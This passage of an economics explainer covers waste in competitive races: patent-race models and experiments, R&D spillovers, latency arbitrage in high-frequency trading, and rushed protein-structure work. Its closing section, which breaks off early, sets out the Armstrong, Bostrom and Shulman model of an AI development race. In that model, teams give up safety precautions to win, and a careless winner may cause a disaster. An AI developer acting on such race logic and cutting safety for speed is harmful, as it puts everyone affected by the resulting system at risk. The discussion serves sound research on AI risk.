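Under this assumption, each firm spends more when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result. Once a firm has paid the fixed cost, its place in the race is worth π = (Wh − x)/(a + h + r). The firm does best when h′(x) × (W − π) = 1, where h′(x) is the extra rate of discovery from one more unit of yearly spending. Winning brings the firm W but ends its place in the race, so it gains W − π. More rivals lower π, so the firm has more to gain from winning now.

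Suppose again that W is 100 and r is 0.1, and that a firm spending x a year reaches a rate of √(x/187.5). Without rivals, a firm's place in the race is worth 43 and it spends 4.3 a year. With one rival, the place is worth 25 and the firm spends 7.5. With two rivals, the place is worth 17 and the firm spends 9.2. Lee and Wilde found that Loury's two conclusions about waste still hold after this change: each firm spends more than is best for the group, and too many firms enter.

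### Why too many firms enter

A firm deciding whether to join a patent race compares its own expected winnings with its costs and ignores how its entry affects the firms already competing.

Suppose joining the simple contest for 100 costs 4 before any other spending. If two firms are competing, each expects 25 from the contest. A third would expect 11.1, or 7.1 after paying the entry cost, so it joins. This cuts the original two firms' expected gains from 25 to 11.1 each, a combined loss of 27.8. Firms keep joining until there are five, when each expects 4 from the contest, which only covers the entry cost. A sixth would expect only 2.8, so it stays out. The five firms together have spent 100 to win 100, whereas one firm alone would have kept nearly 96.

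In Loury's model an extra firm also makes the invention arrive sooner, so one firm is not necessarily the best number. Free entry still attracts too many firms. Where research needs a certain scale before it becomes productive, which Loury calls initial increasing returns, firms enter until their expected profit is zero, although a smaller number would have made a profit. If returns diminish from the first unit of spending, a firm can always make some profit by competing on a small scale, so there is no limit to the number that enter.

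### Races in the laboratory

In both models a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success, so nobody can get ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that such a game is not really a race. If knowledge accumulates, a firm that has fallen behind and cannot jump ahead will stop competing, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Both firms might then stop spending early, which would end the waste.

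In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, firms pass through several stages on the way to the prize, and luck affects how fast they move. Zizzo (2002) tested the model's predictions in *Racing with uncertainty* by having people compete for a money prize by investing over several periods. According to the model, tied rivals should invest more as they near the end, leaders should invest more than followers, and the race should become more like a monopoly as the gap between the rivals widens.

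Tied players did invest more near the end, but Zizzo suspected that this was because players generally invested more the further they had progressed, which the model does not explain. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Investment mostly did not respond to the gap as predicted, and the race did not move toward monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. Followers who keep investing when the theory predicts they will cut back also prolong the duplicated work that makes races expensive.

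Players came closer to equilibrium in an experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025). Pairs of players raced to a fixed level of knowledge. The first to reach it won a prize, and players who tied shared it. In each round a player could make no effort, a low effort that added one point of knowledge, or a high effort that added two points and cost more than three times as much as the low one. If both made some effort, each also gained one point from the other.

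In equilibrium, players who are level both choose high effort. If one player is at least two points ahead, the leader continues at low effort and the follower gives up. Level players would be better off if both chose low effort throughout. They would still finish level and share the prize, but each point of knowledge would cost them less than half as much.

Kassab and Xie paired players at random and anonymously for each race, much as Nash had advised Flood and Dresher to do. Players who were level made the most effort on average, then leaders, then followers, as the theory predicts, and play moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions. Waste was greater in races that began level than in races that began with one player ahead, but there was some waste even in the unequal races, where the theory predicts none. Unlike in Zizzo's experiment, progress depended only on the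 players' choices and not on luck, which may have made the equilibrium easier to find.

Players also respond less to changes in the game than theory predicts. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the set-up decide whether rivals keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. People's strategies were far less sensitive to these changes, and most races drifted towards entrenched leadership. A version of equilibrium that allows for mistakes, in which people choose better options more often but not always, described their behaviour better.

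Chowdhury and colleagues cite an experiment on Tullock contests in which players bid more than the Nash equilibrium amount, even after repeated play. If firms behave the same way, the formulas above understate the waste.

### Gains that the inventor cannot charge for

The calculations so far have included only the racers. But customers also gain from new products, and other firms learn from an invention and build on it without paying. These externalities work in the opposite direction from the losses to rivals, so a firm that ignores these benefits to others may go too slowly.

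Return to the Loury example, and suppose that outsiders gain an amount G when the invention arrives, on top of the 100 that goes to the winner. A small increase in one firm's rate of discovery benefits outsiders in proportion to G × r, because it brings their gain forward. It harms the firm's rivals in proportion to W × a, because it reduces their chance of winning. The equilibrium speed is the social optimum when the two effects cancel:

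G × r = W × a.

With r = 0.1, W = 100 and a = 0.2, that happens when G is 200. Each firm spends 12 at the equilibrium whatever G is, because neither firm receives any of G, but the amount that would be best for everyone changes a great deal with G.

| Gain to outsiders | Best spending by each firm | Equilibrium spending by each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 100 | 9 | 12 |
| 200 | 12 | 12 |
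| 500 | 20 | 12 |

If the invention harmed outsiders, spending should be below 5. If spending did not make the invention arrive any sooner, as in the contest for a fixed prize, outsiders would gain nothing from the race, and no value of G could justify it.

Economists therefore need to measure both externalities. Gilbert, who surveyed research on competition and innovation, reports that studies find research and development (R&D) returns more to society than to the firms that pay for it. The two effects are hard to measure separately because a rival's research can help a firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. If a firm's performance barely changes when its rivals do more research, the two effects may both be small, or they may both be large and cancel out.

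Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two externalities by locating each firm in a technology space, based on the fields in which it patents, and a product market space, based on the industries in which it sells. Two firms can be close in one space and far apart in the other. Research by a firm that uses similar technology but sells to different customers can provide ideas without taking business away, while research by a firm that sells similar products using different technology can take business away but offers less to learn from. Comparing how these two kinds of research affect a firm shows how large each externality is.

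The comparison can mislead because, when a field becomes promising, every firm in it may do more research and also perform better. This would look like a spillover even if no firm had learned from another. Bloom and colleagues addressed this by using changes in American federal and state tax incentives for R&D. These changes affect a firm's spending but have little to do with its neighbours' prospects, so any later change in the neighbours' performance is more likely to result from the spending.

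Using data on American firms over many years, Bloom and colleagues found that the gains from R&D to firms with similar technology outweighed the losses to product rivals. The social return to R&D was at least twice the private return, even though the private return includes business taken from competitors and the social return doesn't, because one firm's gain is another's loss. Smaller firms produced lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they discover. In an earlier version, Bloom and colleagues (2007) also found spillovers when they examined three high-technology sectors more closely.

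In the worked example, the social return on the last unit spent is twice the private return when G is 500, the bottom row of the table, where each firm should spend 20 but spends 12. The evidence therefore suggests that American firms as a whole do too little research, even though patent races push each of them to do more. This is an average, however, and a particular race can still be too fast. The condition G × r = W × a shows that this is likely when rivals are close to a discovery, which makes their combined rate a high, and when outsiders would otherwise wait only a few more months for the invention, so they gain little from getting it sooner.

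A subsidy or tax credit for research would help in the bottom row of the table and make matters worse in the top one, while an agreement to slow down would have the opposite effects. Firms may find such agreements hard to keep. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie review, players could choose whether to do their research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Brüggemann and Bizer write in *Laboratory experiments in innovation research* that joint ventures slow research in Silipo's model.

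Whether that slowdown is a benefit depends on whose gains one counts and how large each externality is. If the two firms in the example agreed to spend 5 each instead of 12, they would gain 6 together, and everyone else would wait about 16 months longer for the invention. If the invention is worth more than about 77 to outsiders, they lose more from the delay than the firms gain. If it is worth 100, agreeing to spend 9 each would be better overall than the race, but agreeing to spend 5 each, which the firms would prefer, would be worse.

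## The speed race in high-frequency trading

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell financial assets within tiny fractions of a second. They race for thousands of small prizes a day and often finish a few millionths of a second apart, whereas a patent race can last for years and ends in one large prize. Economists have estimated how much the trading race costs people outside it, which they can seldom do for a harmful equilibrium.

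High-frequency traders race to trade at out-of-date prices. S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies, trade in Chicago, while a fund that holds shares in the same companies trades in New York. When the futures price jumps, offers to sell the fund stay at the old price until their owners cancel them. The first trader to accept one buys shares in the fund for less than they are now worth. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the time a message takes to arrive.

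Arriving first is expensive. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a $300 million private fibre-optic cable project from 2010 linking Chicago and New York. Firms have since paid for microwave links, trading programs built into hardware, and space on exchange rooftops.

### Why continuous trading creates the prize

Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book. Traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and the exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Market makers are firms that post offers to buy slightly below the current value and to sell slightly above it. They earn money from the gap between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread.

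In the classic theory of financial markets, market makers lose money to traders who know something they don't. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that in a continuous market they also lose money to traders who have the same information. Suppose a market maker and five other firms see the same news at the same instant and respond with identical equipment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its old offer, and each of the others sends an order to accept it. The exchange has to process one message first, so the market maker has a one-in-six chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise a rival buys at the old price and makes a nearly certain profit.

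### Why every firm buys speed and investors pay for it

In a simplified version of the model, everyone can see that a share is worth 100 pence. A market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at 101 pence and to buy 1,000 at 99. Each day, 900 investors trade 1,000 shares each for their own reasons, such as saving for retirement, and each pays the market maker 1 penny a share, or £10. The share's value also jumps 100 times a day, by 10 pence up or down. After each jump, a successful sniper makes 9 pence a share, or £90.

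Write h for the market maker's margin of 1 penny, n for the number of investors, k for the number of jumps and J for their size. If N firms are equally fast, one of them makes the market and the others snipe. For each share on offer, the market maker earns

nh − k(J − h)(N − 1)/N

a day, and each sniper earns k(J − h)/N. Any of the firms can take either role, so in equilibrium the two must pay the same. That requires

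nh = k(J − h), or h = kJ/(n + k).

With the numbers above, h is 100 × 10/1,000, or 1 penny. If the margin were wider, snipers would earn more by undercutting the market maker, and if it were narrower, nobody would want to make the market. The left side of the condition is what investors pay and the right side is the total value of the races, so investors pay the full £9,000 a day that the races are worth.

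Now suppose that the fastest equipment costs £1,500 a day and there are only two firms. If they are equally fast, each can expect half the prize. If only one buys the equipment, it wins every race. The slower firm can still make the market, but it loses to the sniper exactly what it earns from investors. Each cell gives the firms' daily profits in pounds, with firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 races |
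|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds back | 4,500, 4,500 | 0, 7,500 |
| Firm 1 races | 7,500, 0 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms buy the equipment. Their profits attract other firms until there are six, when each one's £1,500 share of the prize only covers its costs. Together they spend £9,000 a day to win £9,000, as in a patent contest with free entry, except that here investors provide the prize. Budish and colleagues found more generally that wider spreads pay for everything the firms spend on speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma whose cost falls on investors through the spread.

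The formula for h does not include the cost or speed of the equipment. If a new generation of equipment is ten times faster, every firm has to buy it and the prize stays the same. If the equipment halves in price, twelve firms race instead of six. Investors would not gain if the firms agreed to stop buying it, either. Each firm in the table would earn £4,500, their joint optimum, instead of £3,000, but the firms would still respond to news at the same time, snipers would still win some of the races, and the margin would still be 1 penny.

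### What the race costs

Budish and colleagues tested their account on the trade between Chicago and New York, using exchange data accurate to the millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the typical profit on each one hardly changed. As the model predicts, competition raised the speed a firm needed to collect the profit, instead of shrinking the profit as it usually does. They valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

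A single trade is little guide to the total, and ordinary market data don't show the races because they leave out the losers, whose orders arrive too late to change the list of offers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain them. The records cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, for the shares of 350 large British companies.

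Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted at the same time on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and some succeeded while others failed. At least one had to be trying to accept an offer, and the others could be trying to accept or cancel it. Messages counted as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first. The limit was the time the exchange took to process the first message plus 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction in the data, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds in total.

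A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's hundred largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, and small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for each share but accounted for 22 per cent of the value of all trading in FTSE 100 shares.

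Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and were also the losers in most of them, as one would expect if only a few firms are fast enough to compete and luck decides between them. They took about 80 per cent of the outdated offers traded in races but had posted only 42 per cent of them, so much of the money came from slower market makers. This differs a little from a model in which the fast firms do everything, but the spread is the same, because in the example above a slow market maker that loses every race also breaks even at a margin of 1 penny.

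The average race was worth about £2, but together the races cost about half a basis point of the value traded, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. They estimated the total at stake each year at about £60 million in Britain and about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide.

### How far to trust the $5 billion

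The worldwide figure is mostly extrapolation. Britain accounts for less than 2 per cent of it, and the British figure itself comes from nine weeks on one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues justify the extrapolation by showing that race profits closely tracked trading volume from day to day in London, but this might not hold elsewhere. In the United States the same share trades on many more venues, so one price change can leave outdated offers on all of them, and race profits could be higher relative to trading volume.

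The result also depends on how close together orders must arrive to count as a race. Windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds give totals between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion, and at the widest setting races make up 44 per cent of FTSE 100 trading instead of 22. A wide window can include traders who were responding to the first order, and a narrow one misses rivals who were slightly slower. Some other choices tend to increase the number of races found. For example, two trading desks at the same firm count as competitors, and so do the senders of some orders who may have been content to wait in the queue.

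The $5 billion is the value of the prize, and nobody has measured how much of it firms spend trying to win. In the model, firms spend all of it if anyone can join the race. But six firms dominated in London, so entry may be difficult, and part of the money may be profit. Investors lose the same amount either way, but the split matters to society as a whole because profit only moves money from one group to another, while spending uses up engineers' time and equipment.

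The strongest counterargument is that the estimate covers only shares. Futures, government bonds and currencies also trade continuously and have speed races.

High-frequency firms and their defenders also complain that critics ignore how much cheaper trading has become. Trading costs did fall as computers replaced people, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and early research credited trading programs with narrower spreads. That does not contradict the estimate, which concerns one part of what these firms do. In 2016 the head of an industry lobby group called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues accept that households need not worry about latency arbitrage when planning their savings, but a 17 per cent cut in trading costs would be substantial for a large pension fund.

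### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed changing the exchange's rules so that being slightly faster is worth almost nothing. In their proposed frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them together at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

Suppose the share in the example jumps from 100 to 110 pence while a market maker's offer to sell at 101 is still in place. The market maker almost always has time to cancel within a tenth of a second. A firm whose equipment is 100 microseconds faster can catch the old offer only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which happens for one jump in a thousand. With 100 jumps a day, the firm gets one chance every ten days. That chance is worth at most £100, while the equipment costs £15,000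 for ten days' use.

Even that chance disappears when several fast firms see the news in time. They all want to buy at 101, but arriving first no longer wins the shares, so they outbid each other until the price reaches about 110. The market maker sells at the new value and loses nothing. Since market makers no longer need to recover losses to snipers, competition between them narrows the spread. A firm now does better without the equipment whatever its rivals do, so it can give the equipment up without trusting them to do the same.

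An appeal to the firms would not change the payoffs in the table, and a firm that listened would lose every race to one that didn't. A subsidy is hardly better. If the government paid the market maker half a penny for each share it traded with an investor, the condition would become n(h + 0.5) = k(J − h), and the margin would fall to 0.55 pence. But the subsidy would cost £4,500 a day and save investors only £4,050. The remaining £450 would go into the prize, because a sniper would gain 9.45 pence a share instead of 9. Subsidising the equipment would bring in more firms.

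Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about auctions using different methods. According to *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025), Jusselin and colleagues used data from the European exchange group Euronext to calculate the best interval between auctions and found that auctions often outperform continuous trading. Others have studied markets that alternate between the two.

### Why exchanges have kept the race going

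At the beginning of 2019 the United States had 13 stock exchanges, which together handled about $50 trillion of trading a year. All 13 used continuous trading, according to an early summary of research by Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim quoted in the blog post *why is it hard for securities exchanges* (2019). A new exchange might offer batch auctions and attract investors with narrower spreads.

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges have a reason not to adopt batch auctions. Competition keeps their trading fees low, so they make their profits by selling speed, in the form of space for traders' computers beside the exchange's own and faster feeds of its prices. Batch auctions would make these products nearly worthless. In their model, exchanges decide whether to adopt a new design, and continuous trading can survive in equilibrium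 even though it is inefficient.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two exchanges each earn 10 a year from selling speed. If one switches to auctions alone, it attracts extra business and earns 15 for a year before the other copies it. After that, neither has any speed to sell, competition removes the profit from trading fees, and both earn nothing. By the condition for repeated games, each prefers to keep selling speed if the chance that the game continues for another year is at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 0), or one third. The exchanges are cooperating successfully, and investors pay for it, as buyers do with a cartel. A new exchange has no income from speed to protect, but it would expect the established exchanges to copy a successful design before it had recovered its costs.

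The argument explains why exchanges might resist, but it does not prove that they have resisted for this reason. Critics of Regulation NMS, the main American rules for share trading, argue that the rules themselves discourage exchanges from innovating.

Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, a short delay known as a speed bump. One version, a one-sided delay, holds up only incoming orders that would accept an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel their offers. This protects market makers on that exchange, but trading remains continuous and the race goes on elsewhere. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved one of them, the Investors' Exchange, in 2016, with a delay of 350 microseconds. In 2020 it rejected a one-sided delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange.

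Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed batch auctions to the American futures regulator, arguing that they would also make sudden crashes less likely, and in 2016 Budish again urged regulators to consider them. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that exchanges have tested related ideas but that no major exchange has adopted the proposal. Continuous trading was still the main system worldwide in January 2025, according to *Optimal Rebate Design*, and in September 2026 *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* still described the speed race as a major feature of continuous markets.

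## The race to publish protein structures

The first scientist to publish a discovery gets more credit than those who publish it later. Scientists can gain speed by spending money, as high-frequency traders do, but also by working less carefully. Economists can rarely measure the resulting loss of quality because few sciences have an agreed scale for it, but structural biology has one.

Structural biologists work out the shapes of large molecules, mostly proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. The usual method is X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow the protein into a crystal, which can take many months of trial and error, and fire X-rays at it. They then adjust a model of the atoms until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. More time on the crystal or the model usually gives a better structure, but it also gives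 a rival more time to "scoop" the researchers by publishing the same protein's structure first.

Journals require authors to upload their structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. The archive records when each team collected its X-ray data, when the team uploaded the structure and when the structure became public. Its software also scores the quality of the work. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to study the reward for winning and how racing affects quality.

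### What second place costs

A team's upload stays hidden until its paper appears, or for a year if no paper does. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this delay to identify teams that had solved the same or a very similar protein without seeing each other's results. They counted a race whenever one team's structure became public after a rival had uploaded its own. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

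In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure a week before Leiden did, and it became public two months before Leiden's nearly identical one. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

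Losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winning teams, 88 per cent of which published. They were 6 points less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, where 32 per cent of winners did, and their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations on average. The winner therefore gets about 56 per cent of the two teams' citations and the loser 44 per cent, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing.

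Winners came from leading universities slightly more often, but based on their records, they would be expected to receive only about 6 per cent more citations than the losers. Most of the penalty therefore seems to come from finishing second. Members of losing teams also received 20 per cent fewer citations for their other papers over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34 per cent fewer.

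Structural biologists expect being scooped to be much more common and more damaging than it is. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, the average respondent put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the data. Respondents also expected a scooped paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations than the winning paper, nearly three times the measured penalty.

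### When to stop improving the work

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model the race as a game between two scientists with the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started, for example by trying to grow a crystal. One who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. As in Loury's model of patent races, neither can see the other's progress. A scientist who works for a time m expects a payoff of

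e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × (expected share of the credit).

The first term is the discount for delay. P is the project's potential, the credit that perfect work on it would earn, and Q(m) is the quality reached after time m. Working longer raises Q but lowers the chance of finishing first, which reduces the expected share of the credit. In the game's only equilibrium, both scientists work for the same length of time. They stop sooner if the gap in credit between first and second place is wider or if a rival is more likely to be in the race.

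Suppose a rival is certainly in the race and is equally likely to have started at any time from a year before the scientist to a year after. Each extra month of work lowers the scientist's chance of finishing first by 1/24, or about 4 percentage points. With credit split 56 to 44, that lowers the scientist's expected credit by about 1 per cent. Ignoring the discount, the scientist keeps working until another month would improve the project by less than 1 per cent. If the loser's paper received 59 per cent fewer citations, as the survey respondents expected, the split would be about 71 to 29, and the scientist would stop once another month improved the project by less than 3.5 per cent.

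A simpler version shows how much this belief matters. Suppose a careful project is worth 100 units of credit and a rushed one 80, an invented figure. If only one team rushes, it always finishes first, and if both work at the same pace, each wins half the time. Under the measured split of 56 to 44, the payoffs are as follows, with team A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 44, 44.8 |
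| A races | 44.8, 44 | 40, 40 |

Holding back to do careful work is the dominant strategy, but with the 71 to 29 split the scientists expected, the choice becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 29, 56.8 |
| A races | 56.8, 29 | 40, 40 |

Scientists may therefore be racing partly because they overestimate how much losing hurts them. But citations to one paper don't measure the damage to a career, so the true payoffs probably lie between those in the two tables.

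A protein's importance, P, multiplies the whole payoff, so on its own it does not change the best time to stop. But a more important protein attracts more effort, which makes a rival more likely. The model's main prediction is therefore that scientists will rush the most important projects most and do them worst.

### What the archive shows

To test the prediction, Hill and Stein needed to know how sought-after each protein was before anyone had solved its structure. They trained a statistical model to predict a structure's citations over three years from facts available in advance, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of earlier papers about it. The model's estimates explain about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank, but they only need to capture what scientists could have foreseen.

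They measured time from the collection of X-ray data to the upload, which leaves out the months spent growing the crystal. For quality, they combined three scores:

- Resolution is the finest detail in the X-ray data.
- R-free measures how well the model fits data that the researchers set aside while building it.
- The third score counts implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

Hill and Stein's main sample contains 16,215 proteins that university and company laboratories were the first to solve. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. The proteins with more predicted citations were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6 per cent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, or 11 per cent faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a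 bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter.

Adjusting for protein size, in case sought-after proteins are larger and harder to solve, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. The same senior scientist also produced worse structures for sought-after proteins than for others, by about half a standard deviation, so the gap is not just a result of careless laboratories choosing fashionable proteins. In that comparison, the difference in time is too uncertain to rely on.

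### The groups with less reason to race

Proteins of the same size may differ in how hard they are to solve, in ways the archive does not record. Hill and Stein therefore examined structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that aimed to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later work easier. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had much less to gain from being first.

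If sought-after proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both kinds of laboratory. Subtracting the change in the structural genomics groups' work from the change in other laboratories' work removes the effect of that shared difficulty. The table shows how work on a protein at the 90th percentile differed from work on one at the 10th.

| | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
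|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to upload | 2.5 months shorter | nearly 2 months longer | over 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Structural genomics groups and other laboratories did work of similar quality on the least sought-after proteins, where rivals were unlikely. The gap in quality grew as the proteins became more attractive. Structural genomics groups spent more time on important proteins, whereas other laboratories spent less.

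Hill and Stein regard 0.4 standard deviations as a cautious estimate, because the structural genomics groups may have cared a little about being first, and subtracting their decline would then remove some of the effect of racing. But the estimate could also be too high. These groups mostly worked on smaller, less studied proteins, and if they skipped the hardest of the important ones, some of the 0.4 would reflect the difficulty of the proteins rather than racing.

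Surprisingly, structures that ended up in a race were hardly worse than the rest when compared directly. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, since scientists respond to the chance of a rival and luck largely decides which projects have one. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures took about two months less work and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This comparison is valid only if nothing but competition makes human proteins differ in quality, which is hard to prove.

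Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very likely and others that a rival was very unlikely. The first group said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the second. They also scored 3.4 per cent lower on planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. Respondents put the chance of a rival at 72 per cent for a project bound for a leading journal and 57 per cent for one bound for a lesser journal.

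In versions of the survey run in nine other fields, from ecology to social psychology, expected competition shortened imaginary projects in every field and usually reduced checks. People may act differently on real projects, and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. But the effects were in the same direction as in the archive, which reflects real decisions. The archive sample ends in 2018, before AI programs such as AlphaFold 2 could predict many protein shapes without a new experiment, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

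### What the lost quality costs

A rough structure is often good enough to show how a protein works, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires more detail, typically a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35 per cent of the structures from university and company laboratories are less detailed than that.

Other scientists' later structures of the same proteins eventually close about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but they usually require a new crystal and new data. In Hill and Stein's example, a biologist could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year but publishes at 3 ångströms after six months. A second scientist then spends a full year reaching 2.5, so the work takes eighteen months in total instead of twelve.

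Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures since 1971, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat. At about $120,000 each, these cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for uncertainty about the price per structure. For comparison, the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, cost about $3 billion.

Hill and Stein offer these figures only as an order of magnitude. An existing structure can make the next one cheaper to solve, and some scientists would probably have returned to these proteins anyway as equipment improved. But the total leaves out the harm from waiting. Where a better version appeared, it took 3.1 years on average, so a drug designer may have waited years for detail that the first team could have provided with a few more months' work.

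The estimate also leaves out the benefit to society of having results sooner. Rushing does little harm where later researchers can build on early work without repeating it. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist surveying egg proteins from hundreds of bird species, who could publish half the survey early and let someone else add the rest. A protein structure is different because the next team has to start almost from scratch.

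A race for credit may not be the quickest way to make data public. Structural genomics groups uploaded their structures about a year sooner than other laboratories, on average, at every level of potential. Their proteins were simpler, but the groups also seldom waited to write a paper. University scientists usually hold back a finished structure until they have a manuscript ready, and it stays hidden until publication.

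### Changing the reward for being first

Structural biologists once had an informal rule that ended these races early. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually did not work on that protein. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, the stage where luck matters most and an extra team improves the odds that someone succeeds. The successful team then had time to do the rest carefully. In Hill and Stein's model, the team works for the socially optimal time if the race stops at that point.

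The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Structural biologists now hide what they are working on. This weakens the threat of retaliation, which can keep competitors restrained in a repeated game.

Journals can change the payoffs without relying on such threats. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the citation penalty for finishing second fell from 16 to 4 per cent, so most of the penalty comes from which journal publishes the paper. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to penalise papers because a rival published first. Leonid Tiokhin of Eindhoven University of Technology, who built a separate model of rushed research, said in Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* that such protection reduces the temptation to rush but is "no panacea".

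Governments can also pay scientists who do not depend on being first. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief on the study, recommends subsidies for collaborative research. The American programme that funded many of the structural genomics groups cost nearly $1 billion between 2000 and 2015, less than the lowest estimate of the cost of repeating rushed work.

Hill and Stein's results support reducing the gap in reward between two teams that independently solved the same protein structure. Hill and Stein do not call for less competition in science as a whole, because competition may make scientists work harder and attract better ones, and they cannot measure either effect with their data.

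## A model of an AI race in which safety costs speed

If a structural biologist rushes, another laboratory can redo the work a few years later, but a team that rushes to build a very powerful artificial intelligence might cause damage that nobody can repair. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which precautions slow a team down and a careless winner may cause a disaster that hurts every team. Economists still build on this model. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) combines this line of work with Loury's model of patent races.

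### The rules of the race

The race has n teams. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

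A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a company's enmity might be below 1 because being first may not bring a large advantage, and because a disaster may threaten the wider economy, which the other companies also care about.

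The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. If μ is 0.1, a team that gives up a tenth of its safety overtakes any rival that has given up none. If μ is 10, a team that gives up all of its safety closes only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

### How much safety each team gives up

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The assumption fits less well once companies release systems that anyone can test and compare.

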